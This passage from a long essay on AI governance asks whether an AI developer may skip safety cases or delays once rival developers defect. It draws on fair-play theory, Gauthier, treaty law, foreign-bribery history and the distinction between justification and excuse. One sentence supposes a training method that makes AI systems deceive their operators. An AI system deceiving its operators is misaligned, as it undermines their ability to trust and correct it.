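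A duty to cooperate may end once enough others defect. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2011) describes farmers who agree to take up arms together whenever bandits approach their valley. The scheme makes each of them much safer only if almost all of them take part, and above some threshold each farmer gains more with every extra participant. Suppose a farmer has twenty neighbours, each neighbour who turns out adds 0.2 units to her safety, and turning out herself is a burden of 3 units. She breaks even when fifteen neighbours turn out, so with a sixth defector her burden exceeds her benefit. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, holds that people treat her fairly only if her benefits at least equal the burden of what they ask in return. On that view, her duty ends with the sixth defector.

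Simmons thinks a duty to hold back can survive a large number of defectors. He imagines a town that protects its water pressure by forbidding everyone to water their lawns in the evening, although half of them could do so without lowering the pressure. Someone who waters his lawn harms nobody but still takes advantage of neighbours who are holding back. Simmons thinks this would be just as unfair if a third or a half of the town were already breaking the rule. For him, the unfairness depends on whether the person watering his lawn still benefits from somebody else's restraint.

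If there are three developers and only C defects, A may or may not be released from its duty. If one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster they all fear, B's restraint may no longer make A any safer. If each careless system adds its own danger, B's restraint still benefits A, but perhaps not enough to oblige it. Suppose a safety case burdens A by 3 units and each careful rival benefits it by 2. With two careful rivals, A gains 4 and ought to do its part. With one, it gains only 2, which is less than its burden, so Klosko's condition fails.

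Simmons, by contrast, thinks people owe a share of the burden in proportion to the benefit they receive, which suggests that A, with half the benefit, would owe half the burden. That could work for contributions to a joint research fund. But half a safety case may not establish that anything is safe, and Simmons admits that some burdens cannot be divided unequally.

A might prefer to choose its own substitute, such as publishing some research. Klosko discusses a woman who dislikes driving and writes her neighbours a poem instead of taking her turn to drive their children to school. She may sincerely think this is a fair exchange, because people tend to overrate their own efforts and judge in their own favour. Klosko concludes that participants in large, high-stakes schemes should follow common rules and settle disagreements about them democratically. A developer that replaces a safety case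 with something it finds more convenient could be biased in the same way.

### Cooperating with likely cooperators

In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) tried to answer Hobbes's fool without appealing to fairness as a separate value. He compares straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever is best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements even when they could gain by cheating, but only with others who are likely to keep them too. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers can expect to do better because they have opportunities to cooperate that others do not. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the conclusion as the claim that it is rational to act morally towards people with the same disposition.

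In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A constrained maximiser holds back if it expects to get more by doing so than the 1 that each would get if both raced, which requires the chance of the rival holding back to be above one third. A straightforward maximiser races whatever the chance.

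Whether a developer does better as a constrained maximiser depends on how well developers can tell which kind of maximiser the others are. Let *r* be the share of developers that are constrained, *p* the chance that two constrained developers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained developer mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and gets 0. A constrained maximiser then averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward one 1 + 3*rq*. The constrained one does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). So *p* must be more than twice *q* if half the developers are constrained, and more than six times *q* if only a tenth are.

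Outside evaluators could therefore make conditional restraint a better strategy by making it easier to tell which developers are sincere. But once B and C have openly skipped their safety cases, A knows they are not holding back, and a constrained maximiser in A's position would race.

This reasoning largely leaves out the people whom an accident would harm. They cannot offer to hold back from training AI systems, because they are not training any. They might bargain for safety with other things A wants, such as their business and their votes, but babies and future generations have nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that people not yet born fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Anyone who thinks it wrong to endanger babies or future generations needs another explanation of why, and that explanation may not make A's duty depend on what B and C do.

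### Can other people's sacrifices create a duty?

Some philosophers doubt that fair play creates duties at all. Robert Nozick, whom Simmons quotes, imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell jokes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. On day 139 it is your turn, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take part. He argues that people cannot give someone a benefit they didn't ask for and then demand something in return, whether they act alone or as a group.

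Simmons replies that this objection does not affect people who accept a benefit rather than merely receive it. In his example, Jones refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then sneaks out every night to take water. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he has gone out of his way to profit from it, so he owes his share. On Simmons's account, someone accepts a benefit by trying to get it or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Taking it willingly and knowingly includes understanding that it comes from other people's cooperation and thinking it worth what one must contribute in return.

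Many benefits of large schemes are hard to accept in this sense because they are hard to avoid. Simmons calls them open benefits, and his examples include clean air and national defence. He concludes that fair play binds far fewer people than Hart and Rawls supposed. Tosi thinks that merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough to bind someone.

If B and C hold back, the safer world they help to create is an open benefit to A. If A never joined them and sincerely thinks the benefit is not worth the sacrifice, then under Simmons's principle it has no duty to hold back, even while B and C do. A would be more like Jones if it used safety tests that B and C had built for participants in a joint scheme. So fair play is a doubtful basis for A's duty to complete a safety case, even before anyone defects. If the duty has some other basis, A cannot escape it by showing that the conditions for fair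 play no longer hold.

### Who can release A?

Hart wrote that the obligation to obey the rules of a joint enterprise is "due to the cooperating members of the society". B and C can therefore lose their claim on A by defecting. The people at risk from A's system keep theirs, because they were never participants and their claim never depended on their own restraint.

May argues that in a cooperative scheme, one participant's violation can suspend the others' ordinary duty not to impose sanctions on that participant. If Anne makes a phone call in the quiet carriage of a train, Bruno may ask the conductor to reproach her, although it would normally be wrong to cause her such trouble. He still may not throw her phone out of the window. He also may not make a loud call himself, because the other passengers have done nothing to lose their quiet journey. May also says that a rule which ceased to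 apply at the first violation would be "unworkably fragile".

Hobbes similarly distinguishes injury from damage. If a master who has promised a stranger nothing orders his servant to give the stranger money, and the servant keeps it, the stranger suffers the damage. The injury is to the master, because the servant had agreed to obey him. Hobbes adds that private people may forgive one another's debts but not robberies, which wrong the whole commonwealth. In the same way, B and C could forgive A for breaking an agreement with them but not for endangering the public. Hobbes thought that nobody could wrong a stranger without an agreement or a state, so his theory does not establish that A has a duty to the public. But few people now would accept that view, and A does operate within a state.

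One test is to ask whether A would owe a precaution if it were the only AI developer in the world. It would still have to find out, before training a system, whether that system might kill thousands of people. B and C's cooperation did not create that duty, so A cannot claim that it lapses when they stop cooperating. A duty to tell B about its training schedule, by contrast, would not exist if A were the only developer.

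The test does not settle every case. A lone developer might owe the public some delay so that governments could prepare, but not the exact two months that three companies had agreed on. And a precaution that A would owe on its own can still become useless because of what its rivals do. To justify dropping it, A would have to show that the precaution no longer helps the people it was meant to protect, not that B and C have lost their right to complain.

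### How treaties separate the two kinds of duty

International law makes a similar division. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) allows states to respond when another party commits a material breach of a treaty, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state can seek to suspend or end it.

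With more parties, the answer depends on whom the breach affects:

- The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among everyone.
- A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- If one party's breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent party can suspend its own obligations altogether. Disarmament treaties are the usual example.

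Suppose A, B and C had a treaty of this kind and only C broke it. A could stop sharing confidential information with C and keep sharing it with B. A delay is different, because A cannot slow down in relation to B while keeping pace with C. If C's breach put A and B at a serious disadvantage, A would have a good case for suspending the delay altogether.

A would still have to follow a procedure, because the treaty does not lapse automatically when C breaks it. A state normally has to tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. A could not quietly stop complying and mention C's breach only when someone noticed.

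Article 60, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), also makes an exception for "provisions relating to the protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals against the people those treaties protect. If one army kills its prisoners, the other must still spare the prisoners it holds, because the protection is for their benefit rather than the other government's.

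The Ukrainian Red Cross (2026), whose own country is under attack, explains the same rule in *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*. States that joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949 undertook to respect them "in all circumstances", and under customary law the obligation does not depend on reciprocity. Reciprocity can still help in practice, and the International Committee of the Red Cross notes that fear of reprisals may contribute to respect for the law. A government may treat prisoners well partly in the hope that the enemy will do the same, but it must continue even if the enemy does not.

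Governments did not always accept that they had to hold back when their rivals did not. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every country in the war had joined it. Many countries that signed the 1925 ban on chemical and biological weapons reserved the right to use them against an enemy that did so first. Governments wrote these conditions down, which suggests they did not expect others to take them for granted.

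A defender of matching could reply that an AI safety agreement would be more like a disarmament treaty than the Geneva Conventions, and that states can suspend disarmament treaties after a breach even though these treaties also protect civilians. This is a fair objection to treating every safety measure as a humanitarian duty. But under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without it. A country that leaves a disarmament treaty may build more missiles, but it still may not fire them at a city. Deterrence does not give A a reason to match B either, because making its own system less safe would not protect A from B's.

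### Which terms could lapse?

The Vienna Convention governs states, not companies, but the same division can be applied to an agreement among developers. Suppose A, B and C agree to the following terms, and B and C then skip their safety cases and start training:

| Term | Mainly protects | After B and C defect |
|---|---|---|
| Do not recruit staff from a rival that has paused | The paused rival | A may recruit from B and C |
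| Tell rivals before starting a large training run | Rivals | A may stop telling them |
| Share safety research | Rivals and the public | A may withhold commercial secrets, but should still warn of serious dangers |
| Wait two extra months so that governments can prepare | The public, through joint action | Depends on whether A's waiting alone would still help |
| Complete a safety case before training | The public | Still applies |
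| Protect the model from thieves | The public | Still applies |

The first term shows how a duty can lapse towards one rival and not another. A rival could use a developer's pause to hire its researchers, who may be impatient to work on something new. If B pauses and C does not, A should not recruit B's staff but may recruit C's. A would need legal advice before agreeing to such a term, since competition law may forbid it and employees have an interest in being free to change jobs.

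Sharing safety research is harder to classify. If A finds that a common training method makes systems deceive their operators, B could use the finding to save money and catch up. A might be entitled to withhold the parts that would mainly help B commercially. But if B is using the method on a system that could endanger the public, withholding the warning punishes B and leaves the public at risk.

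The extra two months are the hardest case because they benefit the public, but perhaps only if all three developers wait. B and C's defection does not cancel A's duty to the public, but A may no longer be able to fulfil it by waiting. If A's delay would still give regulators useful time, or might persuade C to stop, A still has reason to wait. If the delay would achieve nothing, A can drop it but still owes a safety case.

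### Promises to the public

A may have promised the public, as well as its rivals, that it would complete a safety case before training. Could A say that everyone should have understood the promise to depend on B and C doing the same?

Some promises have unstated conditions. If a man promises to meet a friend for lunch but misses it because his child is taken to hospital, the friend would not accuse him of breaking his word. Neither of them would have thought such an emergency needed mentioning. To claim a similar exception, A has to show that its audience would reasonably have taken the condition for granted, not just that A had it in mind.

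Competition is a weak excuse for A to break its promise, because A knew that it had rivals when it made the promise. Under Hobbes's rule about agreements, a danger that did not stop A from promising should not excuse it from performing. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention also supports this conclusion. It sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A could meet the last condition if B and C's defection made its safety case ruinously expensive, but it would struggle to meet the first.

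The wording of a promise also matters. One that begins "Together with other leading developers, we will" gives the public some warning that it depends on the other developers. One that lists exceptions suggests that there are no others. This bears on the dispute over Anthropic's changed promise, because its early editions had exceptions for extreme recklessness by others. A company that calls its policy a living document warns people that the policy may change, but not that the company may ignore the current version whenever a rival is careless.

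A could object that it received nothing in return, so it had no bargain with the public to break. Hobbes would have had some sympathy, because he thought that a bare promise of a future gift was not binding. But he made an exception for someone who offers a prize to the winner of a race. If that person did not want the runners to take him at his word, "he should not have let them run". Employees who turned down other jobs because of A's promise, or officials who put off regulation because of it, are in much the same position as the runners, and A has already benefited from their trust.

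International law has an example of a public promise that did not depend on rivals. Australia and New Zealand had sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1974 France announced that it would end them. The court held that the announcements bound France although no other country had promised anything in return. It also refused to assume that France could change its mind arbitrarily. China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980, but France moved its tests underground. Some international lawyers think the court was wrong to find that France had meant to bind itself legally, and company policies rarely have the same legal force. Even so, the case shows that people can understand a public promise of restraint without assuming that it depends on others doing the same.

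If A wants to be released from its promise, it can ask the people it made the promise to. Hobbes recognised only two ways out of a valid agreement, performance and forgiveness. The public has no single voice, so it cannot easily release a company, though a legislature might replace the promise with a law. A could at least announce a change well before it takes effect, so that employees and officials can respond. That would be more honest than breaking the promise in secret, but it would not fully compensate people who had already relied on the promise.

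A has a better argument if keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to protect. Someone who has promised to drive a friend home should not do so after drinking, and the friend would have no reason to insist. Similarly, if delaying alone would put the public in greater danger, A could say that the public would want it to proceed. A would need evidence about the danger, and the public might reasonably want someone else to judge that evidence. B and C's misconduct would not by itself release A from its promise, just as a company that has promised not to pay bribes cannot assume that the promise ended when a rival paid one.

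## If rivals pay bribes, may a firm pay them too?

Companies that compete for contracts abroad have long faced a version of A's problem. If rivals bribe the officials who award them, a company that refuses may lose work it would have won fairly. Foreign bribery is also the best-documented case of one country restraining its own companies. The United States banned it alone in 1977, persuaded other countries to ban it twenty years later, and in 2025 paused much of its own enforcement because it thought American companies were at a disadvantage.

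### The argument in steps

Suppose a construction company bids for a $100 million road abroad, and two rivals have each secretly offered the minister in charge $5 million. The company's director might reason as follows:

1. The rivals will pay whatever the company does.
2. If the company refuses to pay, it will lose the contract to one of them.
3. The minister will then take a bribe anyway, so refusing prevents no corruption.
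4. It is unfair to expect a company to follow a rule when its competitors gain by breaking it.
5. The company may therefore pay.

This is the level-playing-field argument. Its first three steps are factual claims for which the director may have poor evidence. The director may have heard about the rivals' offers from the minister, who has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

The fourth step is a moral claim, and it does not justify as much as the director needs it to. If the rivals cheat, the company has a fair complaint against them and against the governments that let them do it. But the taxpayers who will pay for the road are not competitors and have cheated nobody. They lose if the winner adds $5 million to the price or saves that amount by laying a thinner road. In *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), the philosopher Richard De George notes that children try the same argument on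 their parents without success. He adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there, and did not argue that anyone was just because they did what everyone else did.

### Green's five conditions

De George was replying to Ronald Green, who thought that the argument sometimes works. In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), Green looks for cases in which common but undesirable conduct is justified, so that someone who joins in deserves no blame. In outline, he proposes five conditions:

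- Refusing to join in would unavoidably do the company serious harm.
- Joining in would not do greater harm to others.
- Joining in would not encourage others to behave as badly or worse, even if everyone knew about it.
- Refusing would not discourage others, even if everyone knew about it.
- Refusing would unavoidably bring more harm on other people than joining in.

The fifth applies to people who join in to protect others, and Green says they must also consider the third and fourth. He interprets "unavoidably" strictly, so a company that could make up the loss elsewhere does not qualify, but one that would go out of business under every alternative does.

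The director's bribe usually fails the first condition, because most companies can survive losing a contract. It also fails the third, because if everyone knew about the payment, other officials would learn that asking for money works, and rivals would learn to offer more. The director cannot object that nobody will find out, since the third condition assumes the bribe is public.

An extorted payment is easier to justify. If a police chief threatens to have the company's workers beaten unless it pays him $2,000, refusing could do serious harm, and paying may do less. The third condition is still hard to meet, because paying invites more demands. Green mentions preventing future extortion as a practical reason to refuse. American lawmakers drew a similar line in 1977. A Senate report explained that a payment to stop an official from dynamiting an oil rig would not be corrupt, but that a company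 could not excuse a bribe merely by showing that the official had suggested it.

Many demands fall between these two. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced their first case under a 2023 law against foreign officials who demand bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). They accuse a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta of taking money from a Tennessee company that booked consular appointments for its clients. Prosecutors have not publicly charged the company. One of several possible reasons WilmerHale suggests is that American law exempts payments that speed up routine official work. But according to the indictment, the consul also put the company's clients ahead of other people. A company that pays to get what it is already owed is closer to a victim than one that pays to jump the queue, because jumping the queue makes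 other people wait longer.

Skipping a safety test is harder to justify than either payment. A might meet the first condition if a four-month delay would bankrupt it. It would fail the second if its system could kill thousands of people, because A's bankruptcy would be a much smaller harm. It would probably fail the third too, since B and C would have less reason to resume testing once they saw A stop.

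A's best hope is the fifth condition, under which A could argue that the public will suffer more if careless developers lead the field. Anthropic gave a similar reason for ending its promise to pause. Green connects this condition to the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate to prevent something worse. He accepts their logic but says they were usually tragically mistaken about the facts. The councils faced a mortal threat that no AI company does, but their example shows how badly people can misjudge what their cooperation will prevent, and A also has a commercial motive to misjudge it.

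### What competition is for

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath observes that competitors constantly do things that would be unkind elsewhere, such as taking a neighbour's customers by charging less. Society allows this because competition benefits people outside it. Price competition gets goods to the people who want them and reveals what is scarce, so companies may undercut one another, make better products and bargain hard.

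The same reasoning rules out tactics that win without producing these benefits. Athletes who train harder or take steroids force their rivals to do the same, but steroids damage the athletes' health. In Hungary in 1994, some paprika makers ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into their spice to improve its colour. Other makers came under pressure to do the same, and so many did that officials had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

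Heath tells managers not to exploit market failures, cheat or look for loopholes, and to "take the high road" by sticking to these rules when rivals do not. He grants that this can be very costly, and that competition puts managers under a pressure to misbehave that surgeons, for example, do not feel. He thinks this pressure may excuse a manager who gives in, but never justifies doing so.

Heath does not discuss bribes in the paper, but the director's plan fails his test. The bribe does not make the road cheaper or better, and it works because the minister is spending other people's money and those people cannot see why he chose the winner. Paying off the violent police chief, by contrast, is hardly a competitive move, because the company is buying safety for its workers rather than an advantage over a rival.

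Skipping a safety test is the kind of conduct Heath has most clearly in mind. He lists threats to safety among the costs that companies push onto others, and says a company that does this has moved its costs rather than reduced them. By this standard, A may keep up by finding a way to complete an equally convincing safety case in two months instead of four. That is a real saving, and B and C can hardly complain about it. But if A saves the two months by leaving out the difficult parts, it has shifted the cost to the public.

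*The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg 2017) objects to deriving moral rules from perfectly competitive markets, because real markets are never perfect. The theory of the second best strengthens this objection, since removing one flaw from a market with many others may not improve it. Heath uses the theory against people who think a nearly perfect market needs no morality, but critics could also use it against his own rules. The objection matters less for lead in paprika, where the harm is plain without any theory of markets. It could matter more for A, whose delay might help a more dangerous developer win.

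Heath adds that companies should not oppose new rules meant to correct a market failure. American carmakers opposed such a rule when they lobbied against compulsory seat belts. A company that says it can't afford to be careful alone has particular reason to follow this advice, because a rule that binds every company would remove its excuse.

### Twenty years alone

In the mid-1970s, hundreds of American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. The best-known scandal involved the aircraft maker Lockheed, which had bribed officials in Japan and elsewhere. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which makes it a crime for American companies and foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. Other exporting countries did not follow. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their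 taxes until the late 1990s.

American exporters complained that the law put them at a disadvantage. In 1988 Congress narrowed it somewhat but kept the ban, although repeal would have removed the disadvantage by letting everyone bribe. Congress also asked the president to seek matching rules from the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In December 1997 more than thirty countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each of them to make foreign bribery a crime and to let the others review how well it enforces the law. China and India, now two of the world's largest economies, have not joined the convention.

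The American ban helped to bring this about, partly because exporters who had to obey it wanted their rivals to face one too. But the ban was not enough by itself, and for most of the twenty years it led few other countries to change their laws. An attempt at an agreement through the United Nations failed in the 1970s, and corruption scandals in Europe made voters and governments there more receptive in the 1990s.

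### What the ban cost American companies

Economists have tried to measure how much business American companies lost. John Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, grouped countries by whether people there reported that the law was hampering American trade. He compared how the American share of imports changed in each group after 1977 and found no sign that the law had hurt American exporters.

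Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991) also studied exports, in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on US Exports*. They found a small loss of exports to bribery-prone countries outside Latin America but none to those in Latin America, where American exporters had the advantage of being close to their customers.

James Hines (1995) found a much larger effect in *Forbidden Payment*. American business in countries with corrupt officials weakened after 1977 on all four measures he examined: direct investment, the capital American companies used per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports. For investment, he compared growth between 1977 and 1982 across countries, allowing for their economic growth. He concluded that the law had made American companies less competitive without making bribery much less important.

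These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A company that builds a factory needs permits, land and tax rulings for years, so it deals with officials more often than one that ships goods to a private customer. A ban on bribery could therefore reduce investment while hardly affecting total exports. Total exports can also hide heavy losses in a few industries that sell to governments, such as aircraft.

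Oil prices soared in 1979, the dollar rose steeply in the early 1980s, and Mexico's debt crisis began in 1982. Any of these could have affected corrupt countries differently from honest ones, which also makes the period hard to study. The government brought only a few cases a year, so some companies may have kept bribing, which could partly explain why Graham found no effect.

The estimated effect of the American law also depends on the comparison used. In an invented example, American investment grows by 20% in corrupt countries and 50% in honest ones, a gap of 30 points. If investment from countries without a ban grows by 25% and 50%, a gap of 25 points, the American law can account for only about five points. Shang-Jin Wei (2000), in *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?*, made a similar comparison, using investment from 12 countries in 45 others in 1990 and 1991. He found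 that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did.

Together, the studies suggest that refusing to bribe was costly in some industries and countries but did not severely damage American trade as a whole. This weakens the second step of the director's argument as a general claim, although that step may still be true of a particular contract.

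Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky later tested whether the common rule worked by studying foreign companies in Vietnam (*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, 2018). Because few managers will admit to bribery, they gave each one a list of things that companies do when dealing with officials and asked only how many applied. A randomly chosen half received a list with one extra item, paying a bribe. If the average answer were 1.6 on the short list and 1.8 on the long one, about 20% of the companies would have paid bribes, though nobody could tell which. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, bribery fell among companies from countries in the convention relative to other foreign companies.

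*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), which the same two researchers later wrote with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, found that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more as the reviews became tougher. A bribe may be worth more to a company when some of its competitors hold back. If AI developers behave the same way, a safety agreement could make a developer left out of it more reckless.

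### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14209* (2025), which told the attorney general to review enforcement of the 1977 law for 180 days and to start no new cases during that time, apart from individual exceptions. The order says that much of what prosecutors had pursued was "routine business practices in other nations". It argues that enforcing the law too broadly makes American companies less competitive and so endangers national security, but it does not estimate how much business they had lost. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), said the law kept companies from "practices common among international competitors", creating "an uneven playing field".

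This version of the level-playing-field argument concerns what a government should enforce. Even if it succeeds, it does not establish the director's conclusion. Someone could think the United States should leave bribery in Mexico to Mexican prosecutors and still think no American company should pay bribes there.

The pause ended on 9 June, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. They direct prosecutors to focus on bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security, shows clear corrupt intent by particular people, or harms identifiable Americans who were trying to compete honestly. The last priority could make competition fairer by restraining foreign rivals rather than by relaxing enforcement against American firms, because prosecutors can charge a foreign company that pays bribes to beat an honest American one, provided the law covers it.

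Enforcement has continued at a lower level. The Justice Department brought seven cases in 2025 and declined to prosecute one more company, which gave up its profits. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review 2025 Developments and Predictions for 2026* calls this the least activity since the law firm began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law in civil cases, brought no cases in 2025. The last such year was 1999, according to Jaeger, a journalist who covers corporate compliance. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the commission had still brought none by mid-July 2026.

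Bribery can still lead to punishment. In July 2026 the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it used customs brokers to bribe Mexican border officials. According to Law360's *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*, the officials let in shipments that had tested positive for impurities, so the bribes also defeated a safety check. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* describes guilty pleas that month by two former managers over bribes in Latin America.

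In other cases the government has tried to withdraw. In May 2026 it asked a court to drop charges over an alleged scheme by the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others to bribe officials for solar energy contracts, arguing that India was better placed to handle the case. The judge dismissed some charges but in September again refused to dismiss the foreign bribery charges, and the government turned to an appeals court, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for September 2026* (2026).

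The government still objects to weak enforcement elsewhere. In July it imposed a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil, arguing in part that Brazil does too little to fight bribery and corruption, as Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) notes.

In *A Year Later*, Richard Nephew (2026) argues that the pause, along with staff cuts and reversals on sanctions, has weakened American leadership in fighting corruption. So far, though, several other governments have become stricter. Miller & Chevalier report that in April 2026 the European Union adopted common definitions of corruption offences and minimum standards for penalties, and Germany introduced a bill to quadruple the maximum fines for companies. In May, British prosecutors reached their first settlement of this kind since 2021, with a defence company accused of failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. A shared rule can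 therefore survive for at least a year after its main sponsor loosens enforcement. It is too early to know whether looser enforcement has won American companies any contracts.

### From a lost contract to a lost lead

The history of the bribery ban gives A some grounds for hope. Disadvantaged companies can respond by asking that everyone follow the rule, and a government that starts alone may eventually get others to join.

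But the United States was a government, and its law applied to every American exporter at once, so none of them lost business to another American company that was free to bribe. When managers were asked for bribes, they also had a good reason to give for refusing, since they could go to prison for paying. And the government could punish some foreign rivals. In 2008 the German company Siemens, whose shares traded in New York, agreed to pay American authorities $800 million over bribery around the world. If A adopts a safety rule by itself, its closest domestic rivals stay free to ignore it, and A has no power to punish them.

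A also has more to lose from going first than the construction company does. An exporter that loses one contract can bid for the next, and can recover some of the loss in countries where officials are honest. A developer that gives up a four-month lead may never regain it, and it can't wait twenty years for the others to agree if they are only months behind. But the harm A might do by skipping the precaution is also greater. Under Green's second condition, A's larger loss would help to justify skipping its safety case only if the danger to everyone else were no larger.

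The industry-wide safety law that Amodei proposed in November would resemble the 1977 ban more closely than a company's own promise does. American developers could obey it without fear of losing ground to one another. They would still face foreign competitors not bound by such a law, as American exporters did in 1977, and the U.S. government would again have to decide whether to ask other countries for a matching law or relax its own.

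## Does competitive pressure justify weaker safety, or only excuse it?

Suppose A skips its safety case because B and C have skipped theirs. Its chief executive might justify the decision by arguing that A did the right thing because falling behind would have been worse for everyone. Or she might excuse it by arguing that A should have done the work but faced more pressure than a company can reasonably withstand. Joseph Heath allows managers only the excuse. People in AI who cite competitive pressure often don't make clear which they mean.

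### Two kinds of defence

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses". Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who drops a tea tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

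Austin also noticed that some defences can be either excuses or justifications. A man who says he was provoked may mean that he lost control, which is an excuse, or that the other person's behaviour entitled him to hit back, which would be a justification. "B and C did it first" is ambiguous in the same way.

In criminal law, the usual example of a justification is necessity. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, because a broken door is a lesser evil than her death. A makes the same kind of argument when it claims that the public would be in more danger if careless rivals led the field. This argument depends on the estimates of total risk discussed earlier. It would be weaker if a law already required safety cases, because courts generally reject a necessity defense when lawmakers have already weighed the same evils, and lawmakers would have known that developers compete.

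Duress is the usual example of an excuse. In a 1971 English case, two young women lied in court because a gang had threatened to cut them up. Lying was wrong, since it could have let a violent man go free, but few people would blame them much.

Legal scholars disagree about how sharp the distinction between justification and excuse is. Kent Greenawalt argued in 1984 that the border is too blurred for the law to classify every defence as one or the other, and some scholars regard duress as a justification. A does not need to settle this disagreement to ask whether it did the right thing.

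### Could a developer plead duress?

The rules of duress vary by country but usually require a grave threat, no reasonable alternative, pressure that would have overcome a person of reasonable firmness, and no fault on the defendant's part in getting into the situation.

In English law, the defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious injury. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many American states have drawn on, requires a threat of unlawful force. Bankruptcy meets neither test. B and C have not threatened A, and they would probably prefer that it finish its safety case and fall behind. English courts also recognise duress of circumstances, where the danger comes from the situation rather than from someone's orders, but it must still be a danger of death or serious injury.

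A moral excuse could be more generous than a legal one, since a company's collapse can put thousands of people out of work. Developers have sometimes described competition as a matter of survival. When Altman declared a "code red" in late 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reported that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. But Altman responded by putting ChatGPT improvements ahead of other projects, so a threat to a company's survival does not always push it towards more dangerous research.

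The largest developers also have enough revenue that they could probably survive a four-month delay to one system. In August 2026 ThePrint put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. However, high spending makes any delay harder to bear, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year. A similar delay could seriously endanger a small developer with a single product.

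It is also hard to show that a developer had no alternative. Huamani and Chan point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and report that OpenAI was delaying its stock-market listing while it continued its safety efforts. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The more often developers make such sacrifices, the less convincing it is when one of them says it had no choice. A could keep selling systems it has already tested while it works on the safety case, cut other spending, or ask its investors for more time.

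Reasonable firmness depends on who is under pressure. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in 1998 that people with a good excuse have lived up to the standards that apply to them, and that these standards differ between roles. On that view, the fear that would excuse a passer-by for staying out of a burning building may not excuse a firefighter. People who choose to build systems they consider dangerous are more like the firefighter. Altman seemed to accept such a standard in September 2026, when he wrote that every frontier company must give the public confidence that it will act responsibly, and that "there is no reason any of us should come to work if we cannot", as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

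The standard for an excuse also rises with the stakes. Austin remarked that inadvertence may excuse treading on a snail, but not on a baby. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, however terrible the threat. Skipping a safety case is not murder, but A needs a much better excuse for skipping one if the system could kill thousands of people than if it is a chatbot that gives bad restaurant advice. A also cannot show that the pressure was irresistible by pointing out that B and C gave in, because most people in a trade may be less firm than they ought to be.

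The last condition concerns how A got into its position. Someone who joins a violent gang usually cannot plead duress when the gang forces him to commit a burglary. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this even to people who did not foresee such pressure but should have. AI developers knew what they were joining. Amodei recalls that long before Anthropic existed, he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

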